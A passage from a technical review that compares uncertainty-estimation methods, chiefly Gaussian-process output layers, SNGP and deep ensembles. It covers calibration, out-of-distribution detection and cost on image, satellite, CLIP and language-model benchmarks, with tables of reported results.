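For the small network, the GP layer makes a large difference on the two hard sets. On SVHN it is slightly less accurate than the softmax, but its NLL of 2.15 is less than half the softmax's and just below the 2.30 of a uniform guess. That is respectable for a model that is right 27.6% of the time, since always assigning 0.276 to the predicted class and splitting the remaining probability evenly among the others would give 2.18. The softmax network could have got 2.14 with the same method.

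The evidence for the GP is much weaker with the deeper network. The GP version is less accurate than the softmax version on all four sets, by 13 to 14 percentage points on the hard ones. On ANOMNIST, the mildest shift, the GP version's NLL is almost twice as high. It still has the lower NLL on Semeion and SVHN, but on both it does worse than a uniform guess and worse than the small GP network.

### How much of the gap comes from the robustmax?

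The robustmax assigns every class a minimum probability, so the GP networks' NLL on any single image cannot exceed about 9.1. On Semeion, the small softmax network averages 9.61, which is above that limit.

Some of the gap is therefore an artefact. If the softmax network had the same minimum probability, its NLL on each error would be at most 9.1. The NLL of a correct ten-class prediction is never more than 2.30, so the network's average on Semeion would be at most 7.4. The limit accounts for at least 2.2 of the 6.8 points between the two networks. It could account for much more if a few images have an enormous NLL, but we can't tell from the averages whether any do.

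The robustmax's limit on certainty does not account for everything. A GP network that was always as certain as the robustmax allows would have an NLL of about 6.2 on Semeion and 6.6 on SVHN at the accuracies in the table. The actual values are 2.84 and 2.15, so the small GP network was less confident than that on these digits. The kernel matters too. On ordinary MNIST images, a GP layer with a linear kernel made about as many errors as one with the RBF kernel but had a worse NLL, although both used the robustmax.

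Bradshaw and colleagues also varied the constant $\beta$, which sets the minimum probability, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

| Output layer | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 23.1% | 1.24 |
| GP, $\beta$ fixed at 0.001 | 22.3% | 1.61 |
| GP, $\beta$ learned (about 0.04) | 22.5% | 1.09 |

With the fixed constant, the GP layer is worse than the softmax, which Bradshaw and colleagues attribute to confident errors. The NLL averages up to 7.2 per error, close to the limit, so the network must have been nearly certain about many of its mistakes. Learning $\beta$ caps the confidence at 0.96 and the NLL of any image at 5.4, and it changed the NLL more than switching from softmax to GP did.

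### Calibration on ordinary test images

NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, and Bradshaw and colleagues did not report the expected calibration error (ECE). Tran, Bonilla and colleagues measured ECE in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (2018) for three ways of combining convolutions with GPs, using ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. The hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues was underconfident. The other two, a version of deep kernel learning and a GP that compares image patches directly without a neural network, were overconfident.

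This underconfidence may explain some of the hybrid's success on Semeion and SVHN, as with the newer ImageNet networks under corruption. It is hard to be sure because the two studies used different networks and datasets.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues approximated the GP with random features, replaced the robustmax with an ordinary softmax, and applied Monte Carlo (MC) dropout to all the weights, including those of the convolutional layers. With a very deep ResNet on CIFAR-100, this model had an ECE of 0.050 and an error rate of 35%.

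But an ordinary convolutional network with MC dropout and no GP did about as well. Tran and colleagues also added dropout to the convolutional layers of Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid. On a shallow CIFAR-10 network, this brought the hybrid's ECE to 0.012, the same as their own model's. So most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over different features rather than from the GP. On the deep CIFAR-100 network, the hybrid with dropout had an error rate of 82% and an ECE of 0.527, another sign that these models are hard to train.

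They also tested MNIST-trained networks on images of letters, which belong to none of the training classes. The hybrid was suitably uncertain when built on a shallow network, but with a deeper one it gave many of the letters low-entropy predictions. Its advantage also shrank with depth in the transfer test. Feature collapse is a plausible cause, since a deeper network has more layers in which it can happen.

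### SNGP against a deep ensemble

Liu and colleagues (2022) compared SNGP with a softmax baseline and a deep ensemble of ten networks, all built on a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The figures are averages over ten training runs. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for clean images and the second for corrupted ones.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
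|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 95.8% / 79.0% | 0.028 / 0.153 | 0.183 / 1.042 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| SNGP | 95.7% / 79.3% | 0.017 / 0.099 | 0.149 / 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4% / 80.4% | 0.011 / 0.092 | 0.124 / 0.768 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 96.4% / 81.1% | 0.009 / 0.042 | 0.114 / 0.590 | 0.967 | 0.920 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
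|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 80.4% / 55.0% | 0.107 / 0.258 | 0.941 / 2.663 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| SNGP | 80.3% / 55.3% | 0.030 / 0.060 | 0.761 / 1.919 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% / 57.6% | 0.041 / 0.146 | 0.674 / 2.078 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 82.5% / 58.2% | 0.028 / 0.064 | 0.635 / 1.752 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

A single SNGP network keeps the baseline's accuracy and removes much of its overconfidence. On corrupted images, it is about as well calibrated as an ensemble of ten ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and much better calibrated for CIFAR-100, but the ensemble is more accurate.

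Whether SNGP beats the ensemble on unknown classes depends on how much those classes differ from the training data. It does so on house numbers, which look very different from the training images. When networks trained on one CIFAR dataset are tested on the other, the ensemble does better, and SNGP improves little on the baseline (0.798 against 0.795 for networks trained on CIFAR-100). One would expect this from a method that relies on distance, because images from the other CIFAR dataset can lie close to the training data in feature space.

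The choice of uncertainty score matters as well. These AUROC values use the largest softmax probability, which ignores the overall level of the logits. The Dempster–Shafer score keeps it:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k)} .$$

This score is 0.05 in the earlier example, which has a cat logit of 5, a dog logit of 3 and eight logits of 0. Lowering all ten logits by 3 leaves the confidence at 0.84 but raises the score to 0.53. Liu and colleagues used this score to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.984.

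On ImageNet, with a 50-layer ResNet, SNGP and the deep ensemble had almost the same ECE on corrupted images (0.045 and 0.047, compared with 0.103 for the baseline). But the ensemble classified 44.9% of these images correctly and SNGP only 41.1%, so the ensemble had the better NLL (2.82, compared with 3.03 for SNGP).

Combining ensembling with SNGP gives the best accuracy and NLL in nearly every case. The two complement each other because ensembling alone can leave a model overconfident far from the data. On two-dimensional toy data, an ensemble of ten softmax networks stayed confident about a distant cluster of points because each member's confidence depended on the distance from its decision boundary. Calibration does not always improve, however. On clean ImageNet images, the ensemble of SNGPs had an ECE of 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP, probably because averaging well-calibrated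 members makes the ensemble underconfident.

Liu and colleagues also write that adding MC dropout to SNGP improves every metric, but in their table for CIFAR-100, it raised ECE from 0.030 to 0.128 on clean images and from 0.060 to 0.116 on corrupted ones.

### Two missing comparisons

The comparison in these tables is somewhat uneven, because Liu and colleagues tuned the scale of SNGP's variance on held-out images but the softmax baseline has no temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone can remove most of the calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images.

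The comparison is less clear on corrupted images. Assuming nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, the baseline's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 falls from 0.91 on clean images to 0.81 on corrupted ones, while its accuracy falls by 25 percentage points. SNGP's mean confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.61, which follows the drop in accuracy much more closely. Temperature scaling can also widen the drop in confidence, because a single temperature lowers middling confidences more than near-certain ones. Ovadia and colleagues found that it closes only part of the gap on severe corruptions, so I'd guess that SNGP would keep some of its lead over a temperature-scaled baseline, though less than the tables suggest.

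The other alternative is data augmentation, such as AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary softmax network with AugMix had an accuracy of 87.5% and an ECE of 0.035, compared with 81.1% and 0.042 for the ensemble of SNGPs without AugMix. So for this kind of shift, changing the training images helped more than changing the output layer and ensembling. This test favors AugMix, though, because blur and noise are not very different from the alterations it trains on. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the softmax network with AugMix had an ECE of 0.131, and adding SNGP cut that by about half, to 0.064.

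### Is it the GP layer or the spectral normalization?

SNGP makes two changes to a network. Liu and colleagues tested each change alone in their 2020 paper and again in the 2022 version, and the results of the two papers conflict. The table shows ECE on corrupted images.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2020 | CIFAR-100, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
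| Spectral normalization only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.272 | 0.268 |
| GP layer only | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.166 | 0.059 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, a GP layer or spectral normalization alone made calibration worse, and only the combination improved it, which fit the theory. In the 2022 experiments, however, adding spectral normalization to the GP layer gave no measurable improvement on either dataset.

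Between the two papers, Liu and colleagues replaced random sampling with the mean-field formula and began tuning the signal variance, which had been fixed. A GP layer that can lower confidences further on its own may no longer need help from the hidden layers. This would explain the 2022 result, but not why the combination worked so well in 2020.

In the 2022 results for detecting unknown classes, the GP layer alone had an AUROC of 0.964 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and SNGP had 0.960. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, SNGP was ahead by 0.011, which is less than the variation between training runs.

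Spectral normalization improved results on other kinds of data. On the bacterial DNA data, it lowered the ECE on known classes from 0.049 to 0.025 by itself, while the GP layer alone lowered it to 0.041. Using both lowered it to 0.019 and gave the best AUROC of any single network, though at 0.672 that is still poor. When the language model BERT sorted requests to a chatbot, the GP layer alone raised ECE from 0.024 to 0.075, while SNGP lowered it to 0.014.

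The method used to constrain the hidden layers also matters. When Liu and colleagues combined a GP layer with DUQ's gradient penalty instead of spectral normalization, the ECE on corrupted images was 0.149 for CIFAR-10 and 0.269 for CIFAR-100. This is no better than the softmax baseline, so the penalty cancelled the benefit of the GP layer.

### A test of ranking instead of calibration

The most critical comparison is *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021). It tested methods that estimate uncertainty in one pass through one network, including SNGP, DUQ and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). DDU fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and treats an image as uncertain if its features have a low density. The paper concluded that these methods detect unfamiliar inputs well but are poorly calibrated under shift.

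"Calibration" means something different in that sentence than in the rest of the literature. Most of these methods output a distance or a density instead of a probability, so ECE is undefined for them. Postels and colleagues therefore measured how well the uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above correct ones, which is a test of selective prediction by the definitions used elsewhere. They used AUROC and a related score based on the accuracy of the most certain predictions.

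They also tested semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, building, sky and so on. One test used artificially corrupted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, and the other used scenes rendered in CARLA, a driving simulator. In CARLA, they trained the networks on midday images, then lowered the sun step by step until it was below the horizon and made the rain heavier. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors, over all levels of shift.

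| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP does better than you would expect from the headline conclusion. It beats the softmax on three of the four tests and comes close to the ensemble on two. The bad results come from methods like DDU, which ranked errors slightly worse than chance in the driving test. Postels and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: much of the information in an image's position in feature space is unrelated to whether the prediction is right. Of the single-pass methods they tested, only SNGP derives its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

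On the driving test, SNGP scored 0.853 and the plain softmax 0.854, a slight exception to Postels and colleagues' claim that SNGP consistently outperforms the softmax. No method improved much on the softmax there; the ensemble gained 0.009 and MC dropout lost 0.011. This was the most realistic of the four shifts, so the large gains on artificial corruptions may not carry over to ordinary changes such as nightfall. In the darkest scenes, all the models whose predictions the paper displayed tended to label the whole sky as "building". The softmax network was the most confident in this error, which a ranking metric computed over all pixels may not reflect.

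On unfamiliar inputs, their results partly reverse those of Liu and colleagues. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.861 on CIFAR-100, far above the ensemble's 0.758. On SVHN the ensemble was slightly ahead, with 0.937 against 0.925. I would not read much into SNGP's lead on CIFAR-100, because the ensemble's score is surprisingly low given that a single softmax network reached 0.893 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

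Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint on the hidden layers and, for SNGP, found no clear link between it and the quality of the uncertainty. The best limit on the spectral norm was 6 for the MNIST networks and 7 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Both are too loose for the distance guarantee, which requires a limit below 1.

### GPs throughout the network

A deep GP stacks several layers of GPs instead of adding a GP output layer to an ordinary neural network, so in principle it represents uncertainty at every layer. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compared deep GPs, and a variant called deep sigma point processes, with deep ensembles on two datasets of numerical measurements. On the first, the models predicted a continuous quantity from the properties of 45,730 protein structures. On the second, they classified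 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity as seizures or non-seizures.

The sigma point models were well calibrated on ordinary test data. When van der Lende and colleagues distorted the input features, the ensembles maintained their performance and calibration better than the sigma point models did.

The main attraction of a Gaussian process is that its uncertainty rises far from its training data, but that same property may explain this result. Under covariate shift, confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does. If a model with an RBF kernel returns to its prior as soon as the inputs move away, it becomes underconfident on every shifted input that it would still classify correctly. The experiment does not show whether this is the cause, and results on small tables of measurements are weak evidence about image networks with a single GP layer.

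*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, by Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), puts GPs in the attention layers of a transformer. A standard attention layer updates the representation of each part of the input, or token, with a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The weights depend on how well the token's query vector matches the other tokens' key vectors. In the GP version, the keys are the training inputs, the values are the noisy targets and the queries are the test inputs. The GP's mean is the layer's output, and its variance is an uncertainty for each token.

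Earlier versions of this idea had to invert a matrix with a row for every token, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of tokens. With $M$ random Fourier features, the same type of approximation as in SNGP, the computation for $L$ tokens is of the order of $LM^2$. Mahfoozi and colleagues report better calibration at competitive accuracy on image and text classification. Their tests included corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The variance enters the network early and later layers process it further, so this claim differs from the one about distance-aware output layers. In particular, the construction does not prevent unfamiliar images from producing familiar keys and queries.

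### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Postels and colleagues comes from whether they measured the level of the confidence (ECE and NLL) or only its order (AUROC). If SNGP's variance is similar for most images, it works much like a single temperature, lowering the confidences to a better level while hardly changing their order. SNGP can therefore have less than half the ensemble's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images in one study and rank its errors less well than the ensemble in the other.

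The networks also differed. The softmax baseline of Postels and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 61.0% on CIFAR-100, while that of Liu and colleagues reached 95.8% and 80.4%. An uncertainty method that helps a weak network may not help a strong one, and vice versa.

Tuning is another problem. For their smaller networks, Postels and colleagues used a mean-field factor of 30 where the standard formula has $\pi/8$, or about 0.39, which is equivalent to multiplying every variance by 76. The factor has a wide plausible range, and changing it can turn SNGP from overconfident to underconfident. Developers have to choose it using familiar images, with no assurance that it suits shifted ones. The two ablations of SNGP show how much depends on such details. A deep ensemble has almost nothing comparable to tune, which I think is an underrated argument in its favour.

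### Cost

SNGP's clear advantage over ensembles and MC dropout is speed. In the 2020 paper of Liu and colleagues, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 3.9 milliseconds with the softmax baseline, 6.3 with SNGP and 38.1 with the ensemble of ten. Postels and colleagues measured a smaller overhead on different hardware, with 0.44 milliseconds for SNGP, 0.36 for the baseline and 5.17 for MC dropout with ten passes.

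SNGP compares less favourably in training, where it took 2.47 milliseconds per image in the same tests, more than double the softmax model's 1.14. This is still far below the tenfold increase from training an ensemble of ten.

SNGP adds a covariance matrix for its 1,024 random features, with about a million entries, rather than multiplying the number of weights as an ensemble does. If each class has its own matrix, the matrices contain about 10 million numbers for CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 36 million weights in the Wide ResNet. They contain 105 million for CIFAR-100 and more than a billion for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so sharing one matrix makes sense when there are many classes.

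An ensemble of SNGPs is the best model in most of Liu and colleagues' tables, but it requires the extra compute of both ensembling and SNGP. By Postels and colleagues' timings, training ten softmax networks takes about as long as training four or five SNGPs. Since five members are usually enough for most of an ensemble's gain, the smaller SNGP ensemble might well be the better use of that time, but Liu and colleagues' tables contain no comparison at equal compute.

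## Do the comparisons hold for large pretrained models?

Most of the image networks in these comparisons started from random weights and learned from 50,000 small images. Developers now often start from a network pretrained on millions or billions of images, then either fine-tune all its weights or freeze them and train only a new output layer. Pretraining makes the softmax baseline much stronger. The members of an ensemble also often start from the same pretrained weights, so they may disagree less.

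### GP layers and ensembles at scale

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested GP layers and ensembles on two families of pretrained transformers in *Plex*. The image models had up to 325 million weights and were trained on up to 4 billion images. The text models were versions of the language model T5 with up to 880 million weights. Tran and colleagues used SNGP's GP layer but left out spectral normalization, because they considered the distances between pretrained features meaningful enough already.

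The table shows the AUROC for separating familiar images from images of unknown classes, using the largest softmax probability as the score. Each ensemble had three members.

| Model | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| GP layer | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.824 |
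| Ensemble, shared pretraining | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.923 | 0.940 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.834 |

The GP layer never changes the AUROC by more than 0.004, and even the separately pretrained ensemble adds at most 0.017. Pretraining seems to matter far more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a softmax network trained only on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.795 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.929 here. This may be partly because these inputs are no longer very unfamiliar, since a collection of billions of web images almost certainly contains house numbers, cats and trucks, even if the fine-tuned classifier has no label for them.

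Changing the score also helped more than changing the model. The Mahalanobis distance fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, as DDU does, and measures how far an image is from the nearest distribution. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the ordinary network from 0.929 to 0.982. The features evidently contained information about distance that the softmax probability did not use, and adding a GP layer did not change that. But like DDU's density, this distance can only rank images.

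Retina scans are a harder test because they look quite unlike web photographs. One experiment trained models on scans from the United States and tested them on scans from India, taken with different equipment. It measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of scans the model declines to diagnose, which was 89.5% for the ordinary network and 89.4% for the GP layer. When the test scans instead showed more severe disease than any in training, the ordinary network scored 94.4% and the GP layer 93.6%. A different output layer, designed to model label noise, scored 91.2% on the scans from India and 96.9% on the scans with more severe disease.

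Ensembles improved with scale, but mostly when their members were pretrained separately. Tran and colleagues combined their uncertainty metrics for images into a score from 0 to 100. A single network scored 92.71. Four networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights scored 92.83, and four pretrained separately scored 93.44, so sharing the pretraining lost more than 80% of the gain.

Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a great deal of computation, which is often better used to train a larger model. Each step up in model size took about four times as much computation, and the larger single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. This fits the argument of Abe and colleagues that a better single network can provide much of what an ensemble does.

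### Frozen encoders under cloud

Most applications of pretrained models to satellite images keep the pretrained network frozen. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the satellite study mentioned earlier, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 frozen encoders, networks that turn an image into features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. For each encoder and each of four classification datasets, they trained a linear probe, an ordinary softmax output layer on fixed features.

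They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at the third level of cloud, and to 0.15 at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole image. Some of those images probably can't be identified from what is visible, so a good classifier should be close to guessing on them, and its confidence should be correspondingly low.

On clean images, the mean ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for the general ones. The table shows the mean ECE at the third level of cloud. The last row is an average of the changes the study lists for each encoder.

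| Output layer | Satellite encoders | General encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| Linear probe with temperature scaling | 0.403 | 0.251 |
| Average of five linear probes | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling had almost nothing to correct, because Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, where the probes were already well calibrated. Most temperatures must therefore have been close to 1. For one encoder, Swin-Tiny, scaling raised the ECE under cloud by 0.07. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all the encoders on clean images (0.064) and the lowest under cloud (0.09). It was probably underconfident on clean images, and this underconfidence improved its calibration under cloud until scaling removed it. Across all 16 encoders, the ranking by ECE on clean images had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking under cloud.

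Averaging five probes helped the satellite encoders a little and the general ones hardly at all. The study calls this a deep ensemble, but unlike in the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, all five members receive the same features from one encoder. If the encoder gives a cloudy image the features of a forest, all five probes will probably classify it as forest.

The probes can't differ much in other ways either. The training loss of a linear probe is convex, so probes trained to completion from different random starts end up with almost the same predictions. Some of the improvement may come from the optimizer, since the five members used a different one from the single probe. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles that share a backbone as a separate category, and write that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from members that differ throughout the network. The weak result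 is therefore little evidence against deep ensembles, but it is a reason to doubt ensembles that share a backbone.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a GP that used inducing points, as in the hybrid network of Bradshaw and colleagues. The GP roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but raised ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

This result is less favourable to GPs than it looks. A model that lowers its confidence everywhere will look better calibrated when accuracy collapses and worse when it does not. A linear probe with a deliberately high temperature would have the same effect, but the study did not include one as a control. The GP also used a linear kernel, because the first choice, a Matérn kernel (which depends on distance, like the RBF kernel), gave unstable fits. With a linear kernel, the GP is a Bayesian version of the linear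 probe. Its variance depends on the size and direction of the features and does not level off far from the data, so the study did not test the distance awareness that motivates SNGP.

### Why abstaining did not help

A developer might accept poor calibration if the system could reject low-confidence images. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by dropping the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest, but under heavy cloud the gain shrank to about zero.

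This is partly arithmetic. If accuracy is 0.15, dropping 10% of the images raises it only to 0.15/0.9, or 0.167, even when the model gets every dropped image wrong. A perfect ranking would therefore gain less than two percentage points.

Their second measure, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, avoids this problem. It subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have at the same accuracy $a$. A random ranking has an excess of about $-a \ln a$, which gives a useful yardstick:

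| Images | Mean accuracy | Excess area | Excess area of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The last column is approximate because it uses the mean accuracies. By this estimate, the ranking by confidence is about halfway between perfect and random at the third level of cloud, and closer to random at the fifth. Confidence still carried some information about which answers were right, but too little to be of much use.

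Overconfidence is a separate problem. At the third level of cloud corruption, mean confidence was about twice the accuracy, so a threshold chosen on clean images would let many errors through. On average over all corruptions, about 10% of the images were misclassified with confidence above 0.9 and had features that moved more than the median, and no confidence threshold below 0.9 would catch these errors.

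The share was 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for the general ones. Lehmann and colleagues found that corruption changed the satellite encoders' features less. On a measure of similarity between the features of clean and corrupted images, where 1 means the same geometry, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the general ones 0.61. If corruption barely changes the features, the probe's confidence is unlikely to fall much. This resembles feature collapse, and it would affect a GP head too.

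The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest overconfident errors.

### CLIP under attack

CLIP has no fixed output layer. It turns an image into a vector $v$ and each class description, such as "This is a photo of a dog", into a vector $t_k$, all of length 1. The logit for class $k$ is the similarity of the two vectors divided by a temperature $\tau$:

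$$z_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\tau}.$$

A trained CLIP typically has a temperature of 0.01, so small changes in similarity have a large effect on confidence. If two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, their logits differ by 5 and the confidence is 0.993. An attacker only has to move the image vector slightly to cause a confident error.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. They used PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Average accuracy fell from 64% to 6% or less. On most datasets, the entropy of CLIP's predictions also fell, so the predictions were more confident on the attacked images than on the originals. A plausible reason is that these attacks run for 100 steps and can keep raising the loss long after the predicted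 label has changed.

Their remedy fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images. It reinterprets the logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{v\cdot t_k+1}{0.07}\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k .$$

The total $\alpha_0$ measures the amount of evidence. With two classes, parameters of 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 100 and 100, but the second pair represents much more evidence. Lu and colleagues use $C/(\alpha_0+C)$ as the epistemic uncertainty for $C$ classes, which is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.01 for the second. Their loss has one term for the correct label and another that pulls the Dirichlet distribution of the attacked image towards that of the clean image.

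Even a similarity of 0.25 gives an $\alpha_k$ of about 57 million, so the epistemic uncertainty would be practically zero for every image. Lu and colleagues therefore compress the values before computing the uncertainty. This may be harmless for ranking, but the absolute values mean little.

After fine-tuning, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 31%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 64% to 54%. In a harder test, with changes of up to 2/255 in both training and evaluation, accuracy was 45% on clean images and 21% under AutoAttack. In that test, the method had a lower ECE than earlier ways of fine-tuning CLIP against attacks, and its uncertainty was more often higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

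This is somewhat surprising, because the second term of the loss trains the model to have the same confidence on both versions of an image. If training achieved that perfectly while accuracy still fell under attack, the model would be overconfident on attacked images. The method also did badly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2%, compared with 11% for an earlier method. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between such images and CLIP's pretraining data. They compare only fine-tuning methods, not ensembles or GP layers, and their attacks target the label rather than the confidence.

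### What is a language model's confidence?

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ to a question $x$ is the product

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},x).$$

For a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single letter, and its probability works much like that of an image class. For a free-form answer, the product of the token probabilities is a less suitable measure of confidence, because it is the probability of one particular wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" 0.4, neither number reflects the total of 0.9 it assigns to Paris.

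One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. If seven out of ten are "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. The method resembles an ensemble, except that all the samples come from the same weights. A model that has learned a wrong fact may therefore repeat it in all ten samples and receive a confidence of 1.0.

The third option is to ask the model for a percentage. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model generates a reasoning trace and an answer, followed by a number between 0 and 1. ECE and the Brier score then work as usual, with each answer counted as right or wrong. This is the only convenient option when a company hides its model's token probabilities.

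According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), training on instructions and human preferences pushes the confidence percentages that models state towards certainty. Yet *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that after such training, these percentages can still be more reliable than token probabilities. Both can be true if the training makes token probabilities even less reliable. The first paper also found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the internal activations of the models it tested, along a direction almost unrelated to the one that determines the stated percentage. So the models may contain better information about their errors than their stated percentages convey.

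The confidence percentages that recent models state are still unevenly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but a worse Brier score than a calibrated random guesser.

ProbabilityBench allows a more direct check because its simulated tasks have known class probabilities. Dai and colleagues generate each case from hidden factors and show the model only some of them. For example, one memo describes a healthcare company's debts and customers, and the exact chance of default given that description is 12.3%. Of 16 models that saw 25 labelled memos per case, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest for credit risk and for detecting covert messages between AI systems. The labelled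 memos come from the same simulated world as the test cases, so these results concern familiar inputs.

### Shifts and misleading prompts

For a language model, a shift can be a change of language or subject. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a correction on maths questions in some groups of languages and tested it on others. The correction is trained on whether sampled answers agree, so it needs no answer key. Averaged over models and language splits, it had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for the raw token probabilities.

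A simpler variant, which used token probabilities to predict agreement, had a low ECE on familiar questions but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the type of maths problem changed. The relation between token probability and agreement apparently differs between datasets, so a correction fitted on one can be wrong on another.

Temperature scaling has the same weakness on language models as on images. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that under shift it removed only part of a language model's overconfidence, and high-confidence answers were still right less often than their confidence implied. Training the confidence directly does not fully solve the problem either. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give a confidence before and after reasoning about maths problems, then tested them on general knowledge and science. Its method improved calibration on these new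 subjects, but visible errors remained.

Misleading prompts are closer to an attack. *CaliDist* (2026) uses them to adjust a model's confidence, by adding distracting material to a question and checking how stable the answer is. Across five benchmarks, this lowered the average ECE of stated percentages from 18.6% to 10.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 22.9% to 12.8% for Gemma-3, both small open models. The result suggests that stability under distraction is a useful sign of a correct answer. The evaluation does not measure the calibration of stated percentages on prompts written to deceive the model, and an attacker who knew the method could look for prompts that make a wrong answer stable.

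### GP heads and ensembles on text

Tran and colleagues did compare GP heads with ensembles on a language model. Liu and colleagues' results for SNGP with BERT had already suggested that a GP layer could work on text. In the larger study, Tran and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to sort requests to a chatbot. For example, the model turned "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats" into the labels "FoodDelivery", "Uber" and "Order". They then added test requests that the chatbot could not handle, some on unrelated subjects and some from the same domains as the training requests. The table shows the AUROC for detecting these added requests.

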